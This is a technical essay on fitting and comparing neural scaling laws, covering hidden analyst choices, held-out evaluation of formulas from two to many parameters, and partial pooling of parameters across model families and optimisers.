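Effective degrees of freedom can also mislead. Janson and colleagues fitted two one-parameter models, both badly wrong, and chose the one that fitted better. This procedure had about 5,630 effective degrees of freedom because the two models fitted almost equally well, so noise decided between them and the fitted values jumped from one to the other. But the squared error was about 100 million noise variances on the observed points and only about 11,000 more on new points, so this instability had almost no effect on predictive accuracy.

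### Choices that no criterion counts

AIC and BIC score only the final curve, so the score is the same whether the analyst tried one formula or twenty. Each break in the curve adds its parameters to the parameter count k, but searching over how many breaks to use does not increase it.

Other choices determine which points enter the fit. For a capability trend, the analyst chooses the start date, which affects METR's doubling time, and the rule for which systems to include. For a scaling law, the analyst may remove outliers. *(Mis)Fitting* lists several examples: one team dropped its smallest networks, two excluded measurements from early in training, and another removed runs that did badly because the network was too large or repeated its data too often. Each exclusion may have a good reason, but if the analyst decides after seeing which points lie off the curve, the remaining residuals will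 look too small.

The fitting procedure involves further choices, including the loss function, which here means the measure of misfit that the fit minimises, and the optimiser, the algorithm that searches for the parameter values. *(Mis)Fitting* tested how much such choices matter by refitting scaling laws to three collections of training runs, varying one choice at a time. One collection held 245 runs recovered from a figure in the paper that introduced the five-parameter law. Starting the optimiser from 4,500 combinations of values gave the lowest misfit. When it started from the paper's published values, it returned almost exactly those values, although a better fit existed.

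The choice of runs also affected the recommended amount of training data. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. Fitting the law only to runs at or below 18 tokens per weight gave a recommendation of fewer than 18 for large computing budgets, while fitting it only to runs at or above 22 gave one of more than 22. Changing the loss function had less effect, though the recommended amounts of data still varied widely.

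### Farseer's search for a formula

In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe an unusually systematic search for a scaling law, which they called Farseer. They trained about 1,000 language models and measured performance in bits per character, which is closely related to the loss. At each network size, they fitted a power law in the amount of data, which gave a coefficient and an exponent. They then looked for formulas relating the coefficient and exponent to network size.

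For this they used a small dictionary of transformations: leaving a quantity as it is, taking its logarithm or raising it to a power. They tried every ordered combination of four, two for each link, and kept the one with the smallest squared residuals. Three transformations give 81 such combinations. A similar search over pairs produced the remaining term, and the result was

L = exp(a₃N^γ + b₃) + exp(a₂N^β + b₂) · D^(−exp(a₁N^α + b₁))

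This law has nine free parameters, and an AIC score would include no penalty for the rejected combinations. Choosing the smallest sum of residuals also may not select the formula that best predicts performance. Li and colleagues calculated the residuals after transforming the quantity they were predicting, so the sums for a logarithm and for an untransformed value are in different units.

The test on new runs is better evidence. Li and colleagues predicted results for six combinations of network size and data that were not used for fitting. One of these networks had 25.1 billion weights, more than ten times as many as any in the fitting set. Farseer's average error was 0.50%, against 2.68% for the usual five-parameter law. If the search had mainly fitted noise, these errors should have been large. Six targets are enough to show that the chosen formula improves on the usual law in this setting,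 but not that it is better than all the rejected formulas. The amount of data also helped. A search that uses a few dozen degrees of freedom does little harm with 1,000 runs, but with 12 frontier systems it could fit every point.

### What published papers report

Li and colleagues released their data and code, so others can repeat the search. Most scaling-law papers make this harder. *(Mis)Fitting* recorded what 51 of them disclose:

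| Detail | Papers that give it |
|---|---|
| A quantified scaling law | 45 |
| The training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| How they evaluated the networks | 29 |
| How they fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved networks | 17 |

The accompanying text gives the figure for analysis code as 19 of 42. According to the table, 23 papers do not describe the curve fitting, so a reader cannot reconstruct the loss function or the starting values. Most of the papers also report no meaningful validation of their law.

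### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to report every formula tried, along with the exclusions and fitting settings, so readers can see whether the forecast depends on the choice. The summary checklist in *(Mis)Fitting* covers the chosen formula and the reasons for it, but has no entry for rejected ones. Even a full list isn't enough to calculate a corrected penalty, because the right penalty for a search depends on how similar the candidates are and how well each one fits. Analysts may also reject some formulas after a glance at a plot and never record them.

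Cross-validation can account for the search if the analyst repeats the whole procedure, including choosing the formula and removing outliers, each time they leave out a group of points. They do this using only the remaining points, then predict the ones left out. If the analyst chooses the formula once from all the data and cross-validates only its parameters, the left-out points have already influenced the choice.

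Nesting works only for decisions the analyst can write down as a rule, and a short series leaves few points for each repetition. It also shares the weaknesses of cross-validation. Choshen and colleagues found that cross-validation can fail to detect the anomalous networks that distort a fit.

Fixing the choices in advance eliminates the overfitting that comes from searching among formulas, but it does not make a poor formula better. It also requires data that the analyst has not yet seen. A laboratory can choose a formula using small networks, publish its prediction, and then train a larger network to test it. Someone forecasting a capability trend already knows the published results, so only later systems provide a clean test.

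## Scaling-law formulas from two parameters to many, compared on held-out runs

A laboratory that has trained networks of many sizes can test a scaling law on existing runs by fitting it to the smaller ones and comparing its predictions with the results of the largest. Researchers have tested formulas this way with as few as two free parameters and with nine or more. The number of parameters is a poor guide to accuracy, which depends more on whether the formula includes the inputs that varied in the experiments and whether its functional form suits them.

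### The formulas in order of size

The smallest formulas predict an error or loss, y, from one input, x, which may be network size, the amount of data or computing power. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) labels four of these M1 to M4 and proposes a more flexible one, the broken law. Larger formulas take several inputs at once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposes the eight-parameter law in the table, and *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes the unified law. In the table, N is network size, D is the number of distinct training tokens, and T is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats.

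| Formula | Inputs | Free parameters | What the parameters are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | one | 2 | The level and slope of a power law |
| M2 | one | 3 | Adds a floor |
| M3 | one | 4 | Adds a delay before improvement begins |
| M4 | one | 4, or 5 with a fitted ceiling | Replaces the delay with a ceiling at the level of random guessing |
| Kaplan | N, D | 4 | A scale and an exponent for each input, with no floor |
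| Chinchilla | N, D | 5 | A floor and a separate power law for each input |
| Muennighoff | N, D, T | 7 | Adds two rates at which repeated data and surplus weights lose value |
| Bryant and Liu | N, D, T | 8 | Adds a term for overfitting |
| Farseer | N, D | 9 | Lets the floor and the effect of data vary with network size |
| Broken law | one | 3, plus 3 per break | Adds the position, size and sharpness of each break |
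| Unified law | any number | Depends on the version | Adds breaks, ceilings and overfitting for several inputs |

"Chinchilla" is the usual name for the five-parameter law of Hoffmann and colleagues, after the language model in their paper. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier law puts both inputs under a single power:

L = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

This saves a parameter but ties the effect of network size to the effect of data. It also implies that the loss could fall to zero.

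Muennighoff and colleagues extended the Chinchilla law to training runs that repeat their data. They replace D with an effective amount of data:

D′ = D + R·D·(1 − e^(−(T/D − 1)/R))

If the fitted constant R were 10, the first few repeats would count almost as much as new text, but no number of repeats could make the data worth more than 11 times its actual size. A second constant similarly limits the value of additional network size once a network is larger than its data can justify.

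Under the Chinchilla and Muennighoff laws, a larger network never does worse. Bryant and Liu's law allows it to:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

The three terms of h represent a network that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. Because the overfitting term grows with N, any fixed amount of data has a best network size, even with unlimited training. L₀ is the loss of a system that gives every token the same probability, about 10.37 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The vocabulary size determines L₀, so it is not a free parameter. When h is small, overfitting is negligible, and no data repeats, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law.

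The overfitting term changes the best way to spend a training budget when data is expensive. Bryant and Liu calculated the best use of a fixed budget, using assumed values for the overfitting constants. When the price of data rose a thousandfold relative to that of computing power, the best plan went from about three passes over the data to about 1,250.

The broken law treats a scaling curve as a series of nearly straight segments on logarithmic axes:

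y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · Π (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

For each break, dᵢ is its position, cᵢ the change in slope and fᵢ the sharpness of the bend. With one break the law has six parameters, compared with three or four in the versions that Großmann and colleagues fitted. On linear axes, M1, M2 and M3 can only fall more and more slowly. M4 can also fall slowly at first and then faster, and the broken law can rise for a while. A network's error sometimes does this in "double descent", where it falls, rises and falls again.

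The unified law combines multi-input versions of the broken law through sums and reciprocals. Its parameter count depends on which terms the analyst includes. With every term for N, D and T, but no breaks and no terms for settings such as the learning rate, its equations contain 25 constants. A break that involves all three inputs adds five more.

### Fitting the small runs and scoring the large ones

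In 2022, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues released a benchmark of scaling curves that made it standard to fit each formula to the smaller runs and score its predictions for the held-out larger ones. The usual score is the root mean squared error of the logarithm, where 0.02 means a typical error of about 2%.

Caballero and colleagues used this benchmark for the first version of their paper. The vision series track a pretrained network's image classification error as its pretraining data grows. The broken law extrapolated best on 63.89% of the vision tasks, followed by M3 and M4 with 13.89% each. On the language tasks, the broken law extrapolated best on 55% and M3 on 25%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because later comparisons use more inputs and stronger rivals.

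The broken law also did much worse than the simpler formulas on some tasks. One series tested an MLP-Mixer, a type of image-recognition network, on the Caltech101 image collection with ten training examples per class. The broken law had an extrapolation error of 0.213, compared with 0.125 for the plain power law M1, or typical errors of about 24% and 13%. M2 and M3 had exactly the same error as M1, as they would if the best fit set their extra parameters to zero, while the broken law used its extra parameters.

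A count of wins treats every task equally, however small or large the difference in error. On one CIFAR-100 series, the broken law won with an error of 0.0236 against 0.0237 for M4, although the standard error of each figure was about 0.001. On a Caltech101 series with 25 examples per class, it lost to M1, with an error of 0.193 against 0.083. Averaged over all tasks, the broken law's error was 0.86 times that of the previous best method, a smaller advantage than its share of wins suggests.

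The tasks are also not independent. All 18 series on the Birds 200 collection come from six networks, each tested with 5, 10 and 25 examples per class, so a formula that suits one network can be counted as the best three times. Part of the difference may also come from the fitting procedures, because the results for M1 to M4 were supplied with the benchmark, while Caballero and colleagues fitted the broken law themselves. A fairer summary would give the distribution of error ratios, with related series grouped together.

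### Whether held-out error replaces a penalty

A single comparison of held-out error between formulas chosen in advance doesn't need a penalty for extra parameters, such as the one in AICc. Parameters that fit noise in the small runs make predictions for the large runs worse, which already raises the held-out error. Unlike AICc, held-out error also measures extrapolation directly.

An analyst can also overfit the held-out runs by trying many formulas on them and keeping the best one. Choosing the number of breaks this way causes the same problem. Caballero and colleagues used one break by default in 2022, which leaves little room for searching. For the unified law, Caballero and colleagues describe choosing the number of breaks without using the largest runs. They hold out some of the larger points in the fitting data, choose the number that predicts those points best, and then refit to all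 the fitting data.

Held-out sets are also often small. Gadre and colleagues' published collection of language-model runs has 35 usable results, of which Bryant and Liu held out four. They draw no conclusion from a narrow margin on those four runs. A penalty for complexity is still a reasonable tie-breaker when there are only four runs on which to compare formulas.

### Six formulas on nine sets of runs

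Bryant and Liu refitted six formulas to nine sets of training runs. They produced four of the sets themselves by training models on heavily repeated data: image classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-100), networks that predict fluid pressure (Darcy), and small language models on simple stories (TinyStories). The other five are published sets of language-model runs, and only Muennighoff's includes repeated data.

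They used the same measure of misfit for every formula and started each fit from many random points. For the main test, they held out roughly the 10% of runs that used the most computing power and repeated the fit on 200 random resamples of the remaining runs. The table gives the median error, with the number of free parameters in brackets.

| Runs | M4 (3) | Chinchilla (5) | Muennighoff (7) | Bryant and Liu (8) | Farseer (9) | Broken law, two breaks (9) |
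|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.295 | 0.331 | 0.335 | 0.127 | 1.363 | 0.308 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 0.621 | 0.138 |
| Darcy | 0.404 | 0.322 | 0.195 | 0.169 | 0.343 | 0.411 |
| TinyStories | 0.331 | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.183 | 0.127 | 0.336 |
| Chinchilla | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Muennighoff | 0.094 | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.060 | 0.098 | 0.095 |
| Gadre | 0.121 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.037 | 0.127 |
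| Porian | 0.112 | 0.098 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.084 | 0.122 |
| Farseer | 0.104 | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.104 |

M4 has only three parameters here because Bryant and Liu fixed its ceiling and simplified its shape. Their own law had the lowest error on eight of the nine sets, and again on eight of nine in a second test that held out the runs with the most distinct data. In those 16 cases, the next-best law's error was typically 1.5 times as large.

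The two formulas with nine parameters did worst on many sets, but not because they overfitted. The broken law and M4 reduce several inputs to one number, so they cannot describe how network size and data interact. On the Farseer runs, the broken law had an error of 0.060 even on the points used to fit it, against 0.009 for the Chinchilla law. Adding a second break, which takes three more parameters, changed its held-out error only from 0.103 to 0.104. These results are weak evidence about breaks in a series where only one input varies. Farseer's law likewise did badly on MNIST because it cannot distinguish repeated data from new data. On the runs it was designed for, it nearly matched the best formula.

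Neither a closer fit nor a lower error in random cross-validation reliably meant better extrapolation. On TinyStories, Bryant and Liu's law fitted the full set of runs slightly better than Muennighoff's, with an error of 0.076 compared with 0.085, but its error on the held-out runs was more than twice as large as Muennighoff's. On the Chinchilla runs, Muennighoff's law had the lower cross-validation error, 0.014 compared with 0.028, but Bryant and Liu's predicted the largest runs much better.

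Some of the wins are also less secure than the reported p-values suggest. Bryant and Liu report p-values below 0.001 for all 16 wins, including the one on the Porian runs, where their law beat Muennighoff's in 62% of the resamples. Every resample draws on the same training runs, so drawing 2,000 resamples instead of 200 would make the p-value far smaller without adding evidence. The 62% figure is more informative, and it indicates a modest advantage.

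### Taking parameters away

Bryant and Liu also tested reduced versions of their law. Removing the whole overfitting term, which leaves five parameters, raised the error from 0.127 to 0.867 on MNIST and from 0.008 to 0.021 on the Chinchilla runs. It made no difference on the Porian runs.

A smaller change gives N and D the same exponent in the overfitting term, which leaves seven parameters. This increased the error on Bryant and Liu's four sets, for example from 0.083 to 0.290 on CIFAR-100. It had almost no effect on the five published language-model sets, except on Muennighoff's runs, where the error fell slightly from 0.060 to 0.051. The eighth parameter is therefore worth having only when the experiments vary network size and distinct data widely enough to determine both exponents.

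The ceiling L₀ adds no free parameter, so AIC would give the formula the same penalty with or without it. But L₀ also affects the predictions. Removing it cut the error from 0.183 to 0.123 on TinyStories and raised the error from 0.127 to 0.173 on MNIST.

Bryant and Liu's law can fail, so they attach a prediction interval based on its errors in test extrapolations. They sort the runs by the input to be extrapolated, fit the law to the lowest 40%, and record its errors on the rest. They repeat this, raising the cutoff in steps of 5% until it passes 85%, and use the spread of the collected errors to set a 90% interval. The intervals are wider on TinyStories, where every formula predicts poorly, than on the Chinchilla runs. The method assumes that errors beyond the last run will resemble those in the test extrapolations.

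Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, had to decide how many parameters to add for a new input. They studied numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number in a network, with 465 language models trained at 3 to 16 bits. Their formula keeps the Chinchilla law but replaces N with an effective network size:

N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−Pw/γw)) · (1 − e^(−Pa/γa)) · (1 − e^(−Pkv/γkv))

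Pw, Pa and Pkv are the precisions of the weights, the intermediate values and the stored attention data. Each has one constant, γ, for its sensitivity. A form with a separate factor for every layer also fitted reasonably well but needed more parameters. Kumar and colleagues preferred a simpler form, whose terms match the parts whose precision engineers choose.

The product assumes that the three effects are independent. To check this, they estimated each γ from runs in which only one part had low precision. These values predicted the runs that combined low-precision parts about as well as values fitted to all of those runs together. As a second check, they trained larger networks, up to about 1.6 billion weights, in a different number format. The best precision was close to the 7 to 8 bits the law had predicted, although the predicted losses were slightly too high.

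Kumar and colleagues fitted ten constants in their training law, but the printed formula has eight: five from the Chinchilla law and three for precision. They gave N and D the same exponent, which removes one constant, and fitted an offset inside each exponential, which adds three. They left the offsets out of the main text for readability. A reader who calculated AIC from the printed formula would therefore use the wrong parameter count.

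### How precisely the Chinchilla runs determine a law

Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants are unlikely to be useful elsewhere, because small differences in implementation can change them drastically. They cite the Chinchilla law as one example. DeepMind, which developed the law, never released the raw results, so in 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs from a published figure and refitted the law. They obtained different constants, and their re-analysis indicated that the original paper had reported its parameters too precisely.

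Small differences in the exponents change how a computing budget should be divided between network size and data. Under the Chinchilla law, the best network size grows in proportion to computing power raised to the power b/(a + b), where a is the exponent for network size and b the exponent for data. With the published values of 0.34 and 0.28, a thousandfold increase in computing power makes the best network 23 times as large and its training data 44 times as large, so the number of tokens per weight nearly doubles. If the two exponents were equal, network size and data would each grow 32-fold, and the number of tokens per weight would stay constant.

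Bryant and Liu's fit to the same 245 runs shows how uncertain individual parameters can be even when the predictions are good. The 95% interval is 0.42 to 1.88 for the floor and 0.11 to 5.11 for the exponent of training length. Yet the error on the held-out runs stays between 0.005 and 0.012 in 95% of the resamples.

The parameters are uncertain because none of these runs repeats data, so T equals D. The terms for training length and overfitting then both describe the effect of data, and the fit can increase one and reduce the other with little change in the predicted loss. The "overfitting" term makes up 64% of h at the centre of the data, but this is not evidence that the networks overfitted, because the term acts as a second power law in data. On the Porian runs, the best estimate of the floor is zero, which would mean that language is perfectly predictable. A law can therefore have a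 low held-out error without giving a reliable estimate of the floor.

### The unified law

The unified law's own paper compares it mainly with the Chinchilla and Muennighoff laws. The unified law extrapolated best on 14 of 23 vision series and 8 of 9 language series. On the original Chinchilla results, which Hoffmann and colleagues supplied directly, its error was 0.0038, compared with 0.0172 for the Chinchilla law. On Muennighoff's data, its error was 0.008, compared with 0.062 for Muennighoff's law.

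The gaps were very large in vision, where Muennighoff's law had errors between 0.22 and 1.05 on the series with two inputs. This was a weak test, because the law describes the loss of language models and has no upper limit, while the vision series measure error rates, which cannot exceed 100%.

Comparing the unified law with three simplified versions is a harder test. The versions differ in how they combine the terms for floors, ceilings and overfitting, but Caballero and colleagues prove that, with enough breaks, each simplified version can approximate the same surfaces as the full law. The full law had the lowest error on 12 of the 21 vision series with two inputs, and at least one simplified version beat it on the other 9. Since all the versions can be equally flexible, the full law's advantage comes from a structure that suits the data better. The fit also regularises the exponents, which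 lowers the effective degrees of freedom.

Neither 2026 paper tests the other's law, and their published errors do not show which law is better. Both use Muennighoff's data, but Muennighoff's law has an error of 0.062 in one paper and 0.083 in the other. The papers use different held-out runs, and Bryant and Liu averaged repeated runs before fitting.

### From loss to downstream benchmarks

Bryant and Liu, like Kumar and colleagues, predict only the loss on text or images similar to the training data. Users care more about downstream performance, meaning results on separate tasks such as answering questions. It is often harder to predict, because accuracy can stay near random guessing for a long time and then improve quickly.

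The table compares the held-out errors of the unified law and the Chinchilla law on both kinds of measure for the same networks. LAMBADA tests whether a system can predict the last word of a passage, and the common-sense score is an average over seven sets of questions.

| Networks | Measure | Chinchilla law | Unified law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla transformers | Loss | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Chinchilla transformers | LAMBADA | 0.021 | 0.011 |
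| Transformers, constant learning rate | Loss | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| Transformers, constant learning rate | LAMBADA | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| Transformers, constant learning rate | Common sense | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| Recurrent networks, constant learning rate | Loss | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Recurrent networks, constant learning rate | LAMBADA | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Recurrent networks, constant learning rate | Common sense | 0.052 | 0.012 |

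The unified law's errors are 1.6 to 3.6 times larger on downstream measures than on the loss. The Chinchilla law's errors don't follow this pattern, mainly because it already predicts the loss poorly when the learning rate is constant. These five downstream series cannot show what share of benchmarks scale predictably. An average over seven sets of questions may also rise smoothly even if the individual scores do not.

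Sparse parity, an artificial task, shows why some jumps in performance are hard to predict. A network sees 40 binary digits and has to learn whether the number of ones among four particular digits is odd or even. Its error barely moves for the first few hundred training steps, then drops. The unified law predicted the drop correctly from smaller runs, with each point averaged over more than 100 repetitions. Caballero and colleagues then simulated the task without noise, as if averaging over unlimited repetitions. Even then, the law could extrapolate past a break only if some of the fitted points were close enough to the break.

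## Refitting a scaling law for each model family or benchmark

Bryant and Liu fitted their eight-parameter law separately to each of nine sets of training runs, using 72 parameters in all. A single fit to all nine sets would have needed only eight, but it would have forced image classifiers and language models to have the same floor and exponents. Most choices between one fit and many are less clear, because networks from two laboratories may differ in architecture and training data yet respond to extra size in nearly the same way, and two benchmarks may measure nearly the same skill.

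### One fit, separate fits and partial pooling

Statisticians call a single fit to all groups "complete pooling" and a separate fit to each group "no pooling". Partial pooling, which lies between them, gives each group its own parameter value but treats these values as draws from a common distribution, whose mean and spread are estimated from all the groups together. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) recommends deciding case by case, but suggests complete pooling as a natural first option because it has the fewest parameters and predicts unseen data more reliably than no pooling. Partial pooling helps most when groups have few observations, since each group's estimate also draws on data from the others, but *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) notes that it usually takes much more computation.

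An analyst can also share some parameters and refit others. With J groups and a formula of p parameters, s of them shared, the number of free parameters is

k = s + J(p − s)

Suppose we fit the five-parameter Chinchilla law to 80 results, from ten model families of eight systems each. The last three columns of the table show the largest factor by which the residual variance can rise from one row to the next before each criterion prefers the upper row. The noise variance counts as one more parameter.

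| What the families share | Free parameters | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | | | |
| Both exponents | 32 | 1.57 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Everything except the floor | 14 | 1.57 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Everything | 5 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

AIC is too lenient about separate exponents here. Even if all ten families have the same two exponents, refitting them adds 18 parameters that absorb noise, so the residual variance is typically about 1.6 times as large with shared exponents as with separate ones. Since AIC's limit is 1.57, it would choose needless separate exponents in slightly more than half of all samples. BIC would make this mistake less than 1% of the time, and AICc almost never. (These figures treat the law as linear in its parameters.)

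AICc errs in the other direction, favoring shared exponents even when separate ones would predict better. Within the range of the data, separate exponents improve predictions once the squared errors caused by sharing, summed over the 80 points, exceed 18 times the noise variance, because estimating 18 extra parameters adds that much error. BIC typically switches to separate exponents when this sum reaches about 32 times the noise variance, but AICc switches only at about 225 times. AICc's threshold is so high partly because fitting 50 parameters leaves too few degrees of freedom to estimate the noise well.

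Partial pooling is a compromise between sharing one exponent across all families and fitting each family separately. Suppose the true exponents of the ten families have a standard deviation of 0.05, and each family's own data determine its exponent with a standard error of 0.05. Each estimate then moves halfway to the average, so if the average is 0.35, a separate estimate of 0.45 becomes 0.40. With four times as much data, that family's standard error would be 0.025 and its estimate would move only to 0.43. Across the ten families, the exponent uses about 5.5 effective degrees of freedom, compared with 1 for a shared value and 10 for separate ones. The method requires an estimate of how much the true exponents vary, and with ten families and standard errors this large, that estimate is uncertain by about half its value.

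Two versions with the same k can also make different assumptions, depending on which parameters are shared. Sharing the exponents while refitting the coefficients makes the same assumption in any units, but sharing the coefficient A while refitting the exponent makes an assumption that depends on the units of model size. For example, if two families share A and have exponents of 0.30 and 0.35, their size terms at a billion weights differ 2.8-fold when size is measured in single weights but are equal when it is measured in billions of weights.

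### Forster and Sober's argument, and Norton's objection

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave a general reason to expect shared parameters to predict better, in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). They start from AIC, which estimates accuracy on new data by penalizing a model for each parameter. A unified theory has fewer parameters than a group of separate theories because it uses the same ones for every data set. If it fits about as well as they do, it has the higher estimated accuracy, without any assumption that nature is simple.

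For the ten families, this means that shared exponents predict better if they lower the log-likelihood by less than 18. Forster and Sober applied the same reasoning to the history of science, including the choice between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy. Ptolemy's system gives each planet a separate motion to explain an effect that Copernicus attributes to one cause, the Earth's orbit.

Norton, in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, calls this extension an overreach, because Akaike's correction is for finding a true relation behind random noise, and the case for Copernicus did not depend on noise. Norton's main objection is that simplicity does not justify the correction even where it applies. The penalty for parameters follows from an assumption about the world, that the truth is among the formula's possible curves, and readers then interpret the penalty as a reward for simplicity.

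Norton supports this with a contrived example. Someone fits a formula with two parameters, then defines a "new" formula in which the second parameter is a constant equal to its fitted value. The new formula fits equally well with one fewer parameter, so it has a lower AIC. Only someone who knows where the constant came from can tell that the reduction in parameters is spurious. The same can happen with scaling laws. If an analyst fits an exponent of 0.34 to ten model families and then publishes a law with 0.34 as a constant, the law's AIC is 2 lower than it should be. The reduction is genuine if the value came from earlier, unrelated runs.

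The noise in scaling-law data is real, so Norton's complaint about astronomy does not apply to them, and Forster and Sober's conclusion holds as long as the shared values are close to the true ones for every family. Counting parameters cannot establish whether they are close, because that depends on the families themselves. If the exponents differ between families, the shared law cannot be true of all of them, and the derivation's central assumption fails for that law. An analyst who wants to apply the shared values to a new family needs some reason to think it resembles the old ones, such as a similar architecture or a successful prediction on systems outside the fit.

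### Borrowed parameters across model families

Model families with very different fitted parameters can still have similar curves, because a change in one parameter can offset a change in another. Choshen and colleagues, who found large differences between families in all five parameters, therefore also tested whether parameter values from one family would work for another. They fixed the coefficient and exponent for network size at the values in Muennighoff's published law and fitted only the other three parameters for each family.

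Borrowed values for the size term, A/N^a, make it possible to forecast from the training record of a single network. With only one size, this term is a constant that the fit cannot distinguish from the floor, so the family's own data contain no information about the effect of size. The remaining parameters are estimated from checkpoints, the network's saved states at successive points in training.

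The accuracy of the predictions varied widely. Checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight OLMo network predicted the loss of the 7-billion-weight version with an error below 1%. For OPT-175B, which has 175 billion weights, the errors were 37%, 25% and 15% when predicting from networks with 8.7, 13 and 30 billion weights. The difference in size between the networks explains only part of this variation. OPT's step from 30 to 175 billion weights is slightly less than sixfold, smaller than OLMo's sevenfold step, but the error was more than 15 times as large.

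Choshen and colleagues consider 4% the best error one can usually expect, and they argue that forecasts with errors of up to 20% can still be used to distinguish between many design choices. The forecast for OPT, with an error of 15%, is usable by that standard. But its error is only three percentage points below the 18% average, across all the families, of a baseline that assumes the largest network will do no better than the best smaller one.

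The OPT family also has enough models to refit all five parameters. Choshen and colleagues fitted them to the four smallest models and predicted the largest with an error below 10%. Several small models from the same family were more useful than one much larger model combined with size parameters from other families.

Borrowing worked for most families, though with larger errors than in the family that supplied the values. The clear exception was T5-Pile, an encoder-decoder, which processes its input with a separate part of the network before producing any text. Most of the other families are decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models. This fits Norton's view, because knowing the architecture, unlike knowing the number of parameters saved, helps an analyst judge when borrowing is safe.

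Checkpoints also give a refit more data points. Choshen and colleagues found that laws fitted to losses from throughout training predicted final losses much better than laws fitted only to the ends of runs. Data from the very start of training did not help, and removing the first 10 billion tokens cut errors for the OPT and Pythia families from above 15% to between 4% and 10%. However, successive checkpoints of one network are strongly correlated, and they cannot be used to estimate the effect of network size, however many there are.

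### Separate laws for each training optimiser

Training runs can also be grouped by optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, the standard choice, with four newer optimisers: Muon, Scion, Shampoo and SOAP. They trained language models with 50 million to 1.5 billion weights on 30 to 200 tokens per weight.

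Fitting a separate Chinchilla law for each optimiser requires 25 parameters in total. The fitted exponents for network size ranged from 0.34 to 0.49, and the coefficient A ranged from 449 to 4,966. Leaving out one run at a time gave AdamW's estimate of A a standard deviation of 4,612, nearly as large as the estimate itself.

These fits make the exponents look more different than the evidence warrants. Volkova and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.05 for the size exponents across the leave-one-out fits, but those fits vary little because they share almost all their data. The usual jackknife formula multiplies these standard deviations by √(m−1), where m is the number of runs for the optimiser. With 17 runs, for example, a reported 0.03 would give a standard error of 0.12, almost as large as the range of estimates.

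Their alternative keeps one law and rescales its inputs for each optimiser:

L = E + A/(ρN·N)^a + B/(ρD·D)^b

They fitted E, A, B, a and b to the AdamW runs, held them fixed, and then fitted only ρN and ρD for each of the other four optimisers, for a total of 13 parameters. This is equivalent to sharing the floor and both exponents while refitting the two coefficients, because ρN only changes the effective A and ρD only changes the effective B, but the rescaled form is easier to interpret. For networks of the OLMo design, Muon's ρD was 2.08, so training with Muon on a given amount of text was about as effective as training with AdamW on twice as much. The values of ρN were all between 0.95 and 1.02, so the optimisers differed mainly in data efficiency.

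Volkova and colleagues then fitted both the shared law and the separate laws to networks with fewer than a billion weights and predicted the losses at 1.5 billion. The shared law's error was less than half that of the separate fits. Within the fitted range, however, its reported errors were roughly 3 to 27 times those in the published table of separate fits. Selecting by AIC on such figures would favor the separate fits, although they extrapolated worse. The test has only one target size, but the result is plausible because parameters that compensate for each other within the fitted range can stop doing so outside it.

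However, sharing the exponent for data prevents the law from describing an optimiser that improves relative to AdamW as training gets longer. If ρN is 1 and ρD is 2, the optimiser needs half as much data as AdamW on both short and long runs. Volkova and colleagues' own theory gives a reason to doubt that the exponent is shared. In the simplified problem they analyse, an accelerated form of gradient descent has a different exponent from the ordinary form. They reconcile this with their law by assuming that a further transformation relates theoretical losses to measured ones.

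*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* reports a gain of this kind. ADANA, an optimiser that averages over a lengthening stretch of past updates, starts slightly behind AdamW on short runs and increasingly outperforms it on long ones. A shared data exponent would hide this result, so the study refits that exponent for each optimiser. It shares only the floor E and the exponent for network size, m:

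L = E + [A·p^(−m/κ) + B·t^(−β)]^κ

Here p and t are network size and training tokens in convenient units. Each of the four optimisers has its own A, B, β and κ, so the formula, called Skaling, has 2 + 4 × 4 = 18 free parameters. Fitting m separately for each optimiser would raise the total to 21. The case for sharing m is that the 76 losses cover up to nine training lengths but only three network sizes (51, 124 and 253 million weights), which is too few to determine four separate size exponents.

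The study also tested an "additive" formula that measures training length in tokens per weight. The table compares both formulas with the Chinchilla law, with errors in thousandths of a unit of loss.

| Formula | Size exponent | Parameters | AICc | BIC | Error on longest runs | Error on an omitted size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skaling | Shared | 18 | −822.8 | −792.8 | 7.0 | 59 |
| Skaling | Refitted | 21 | −819.9 | −788.1 | 7.7 | 184 |
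| Additive | Shared | 18 | −821.8 | −791.9 | 6.9 | 36 |
| Additive | Refitted | 21 | −818.2 | −786.4 | 7.7 | 14 |
| Chinchilla | Refitted | 17 | −600.5 | −571.5 | Not tested | Not tested |

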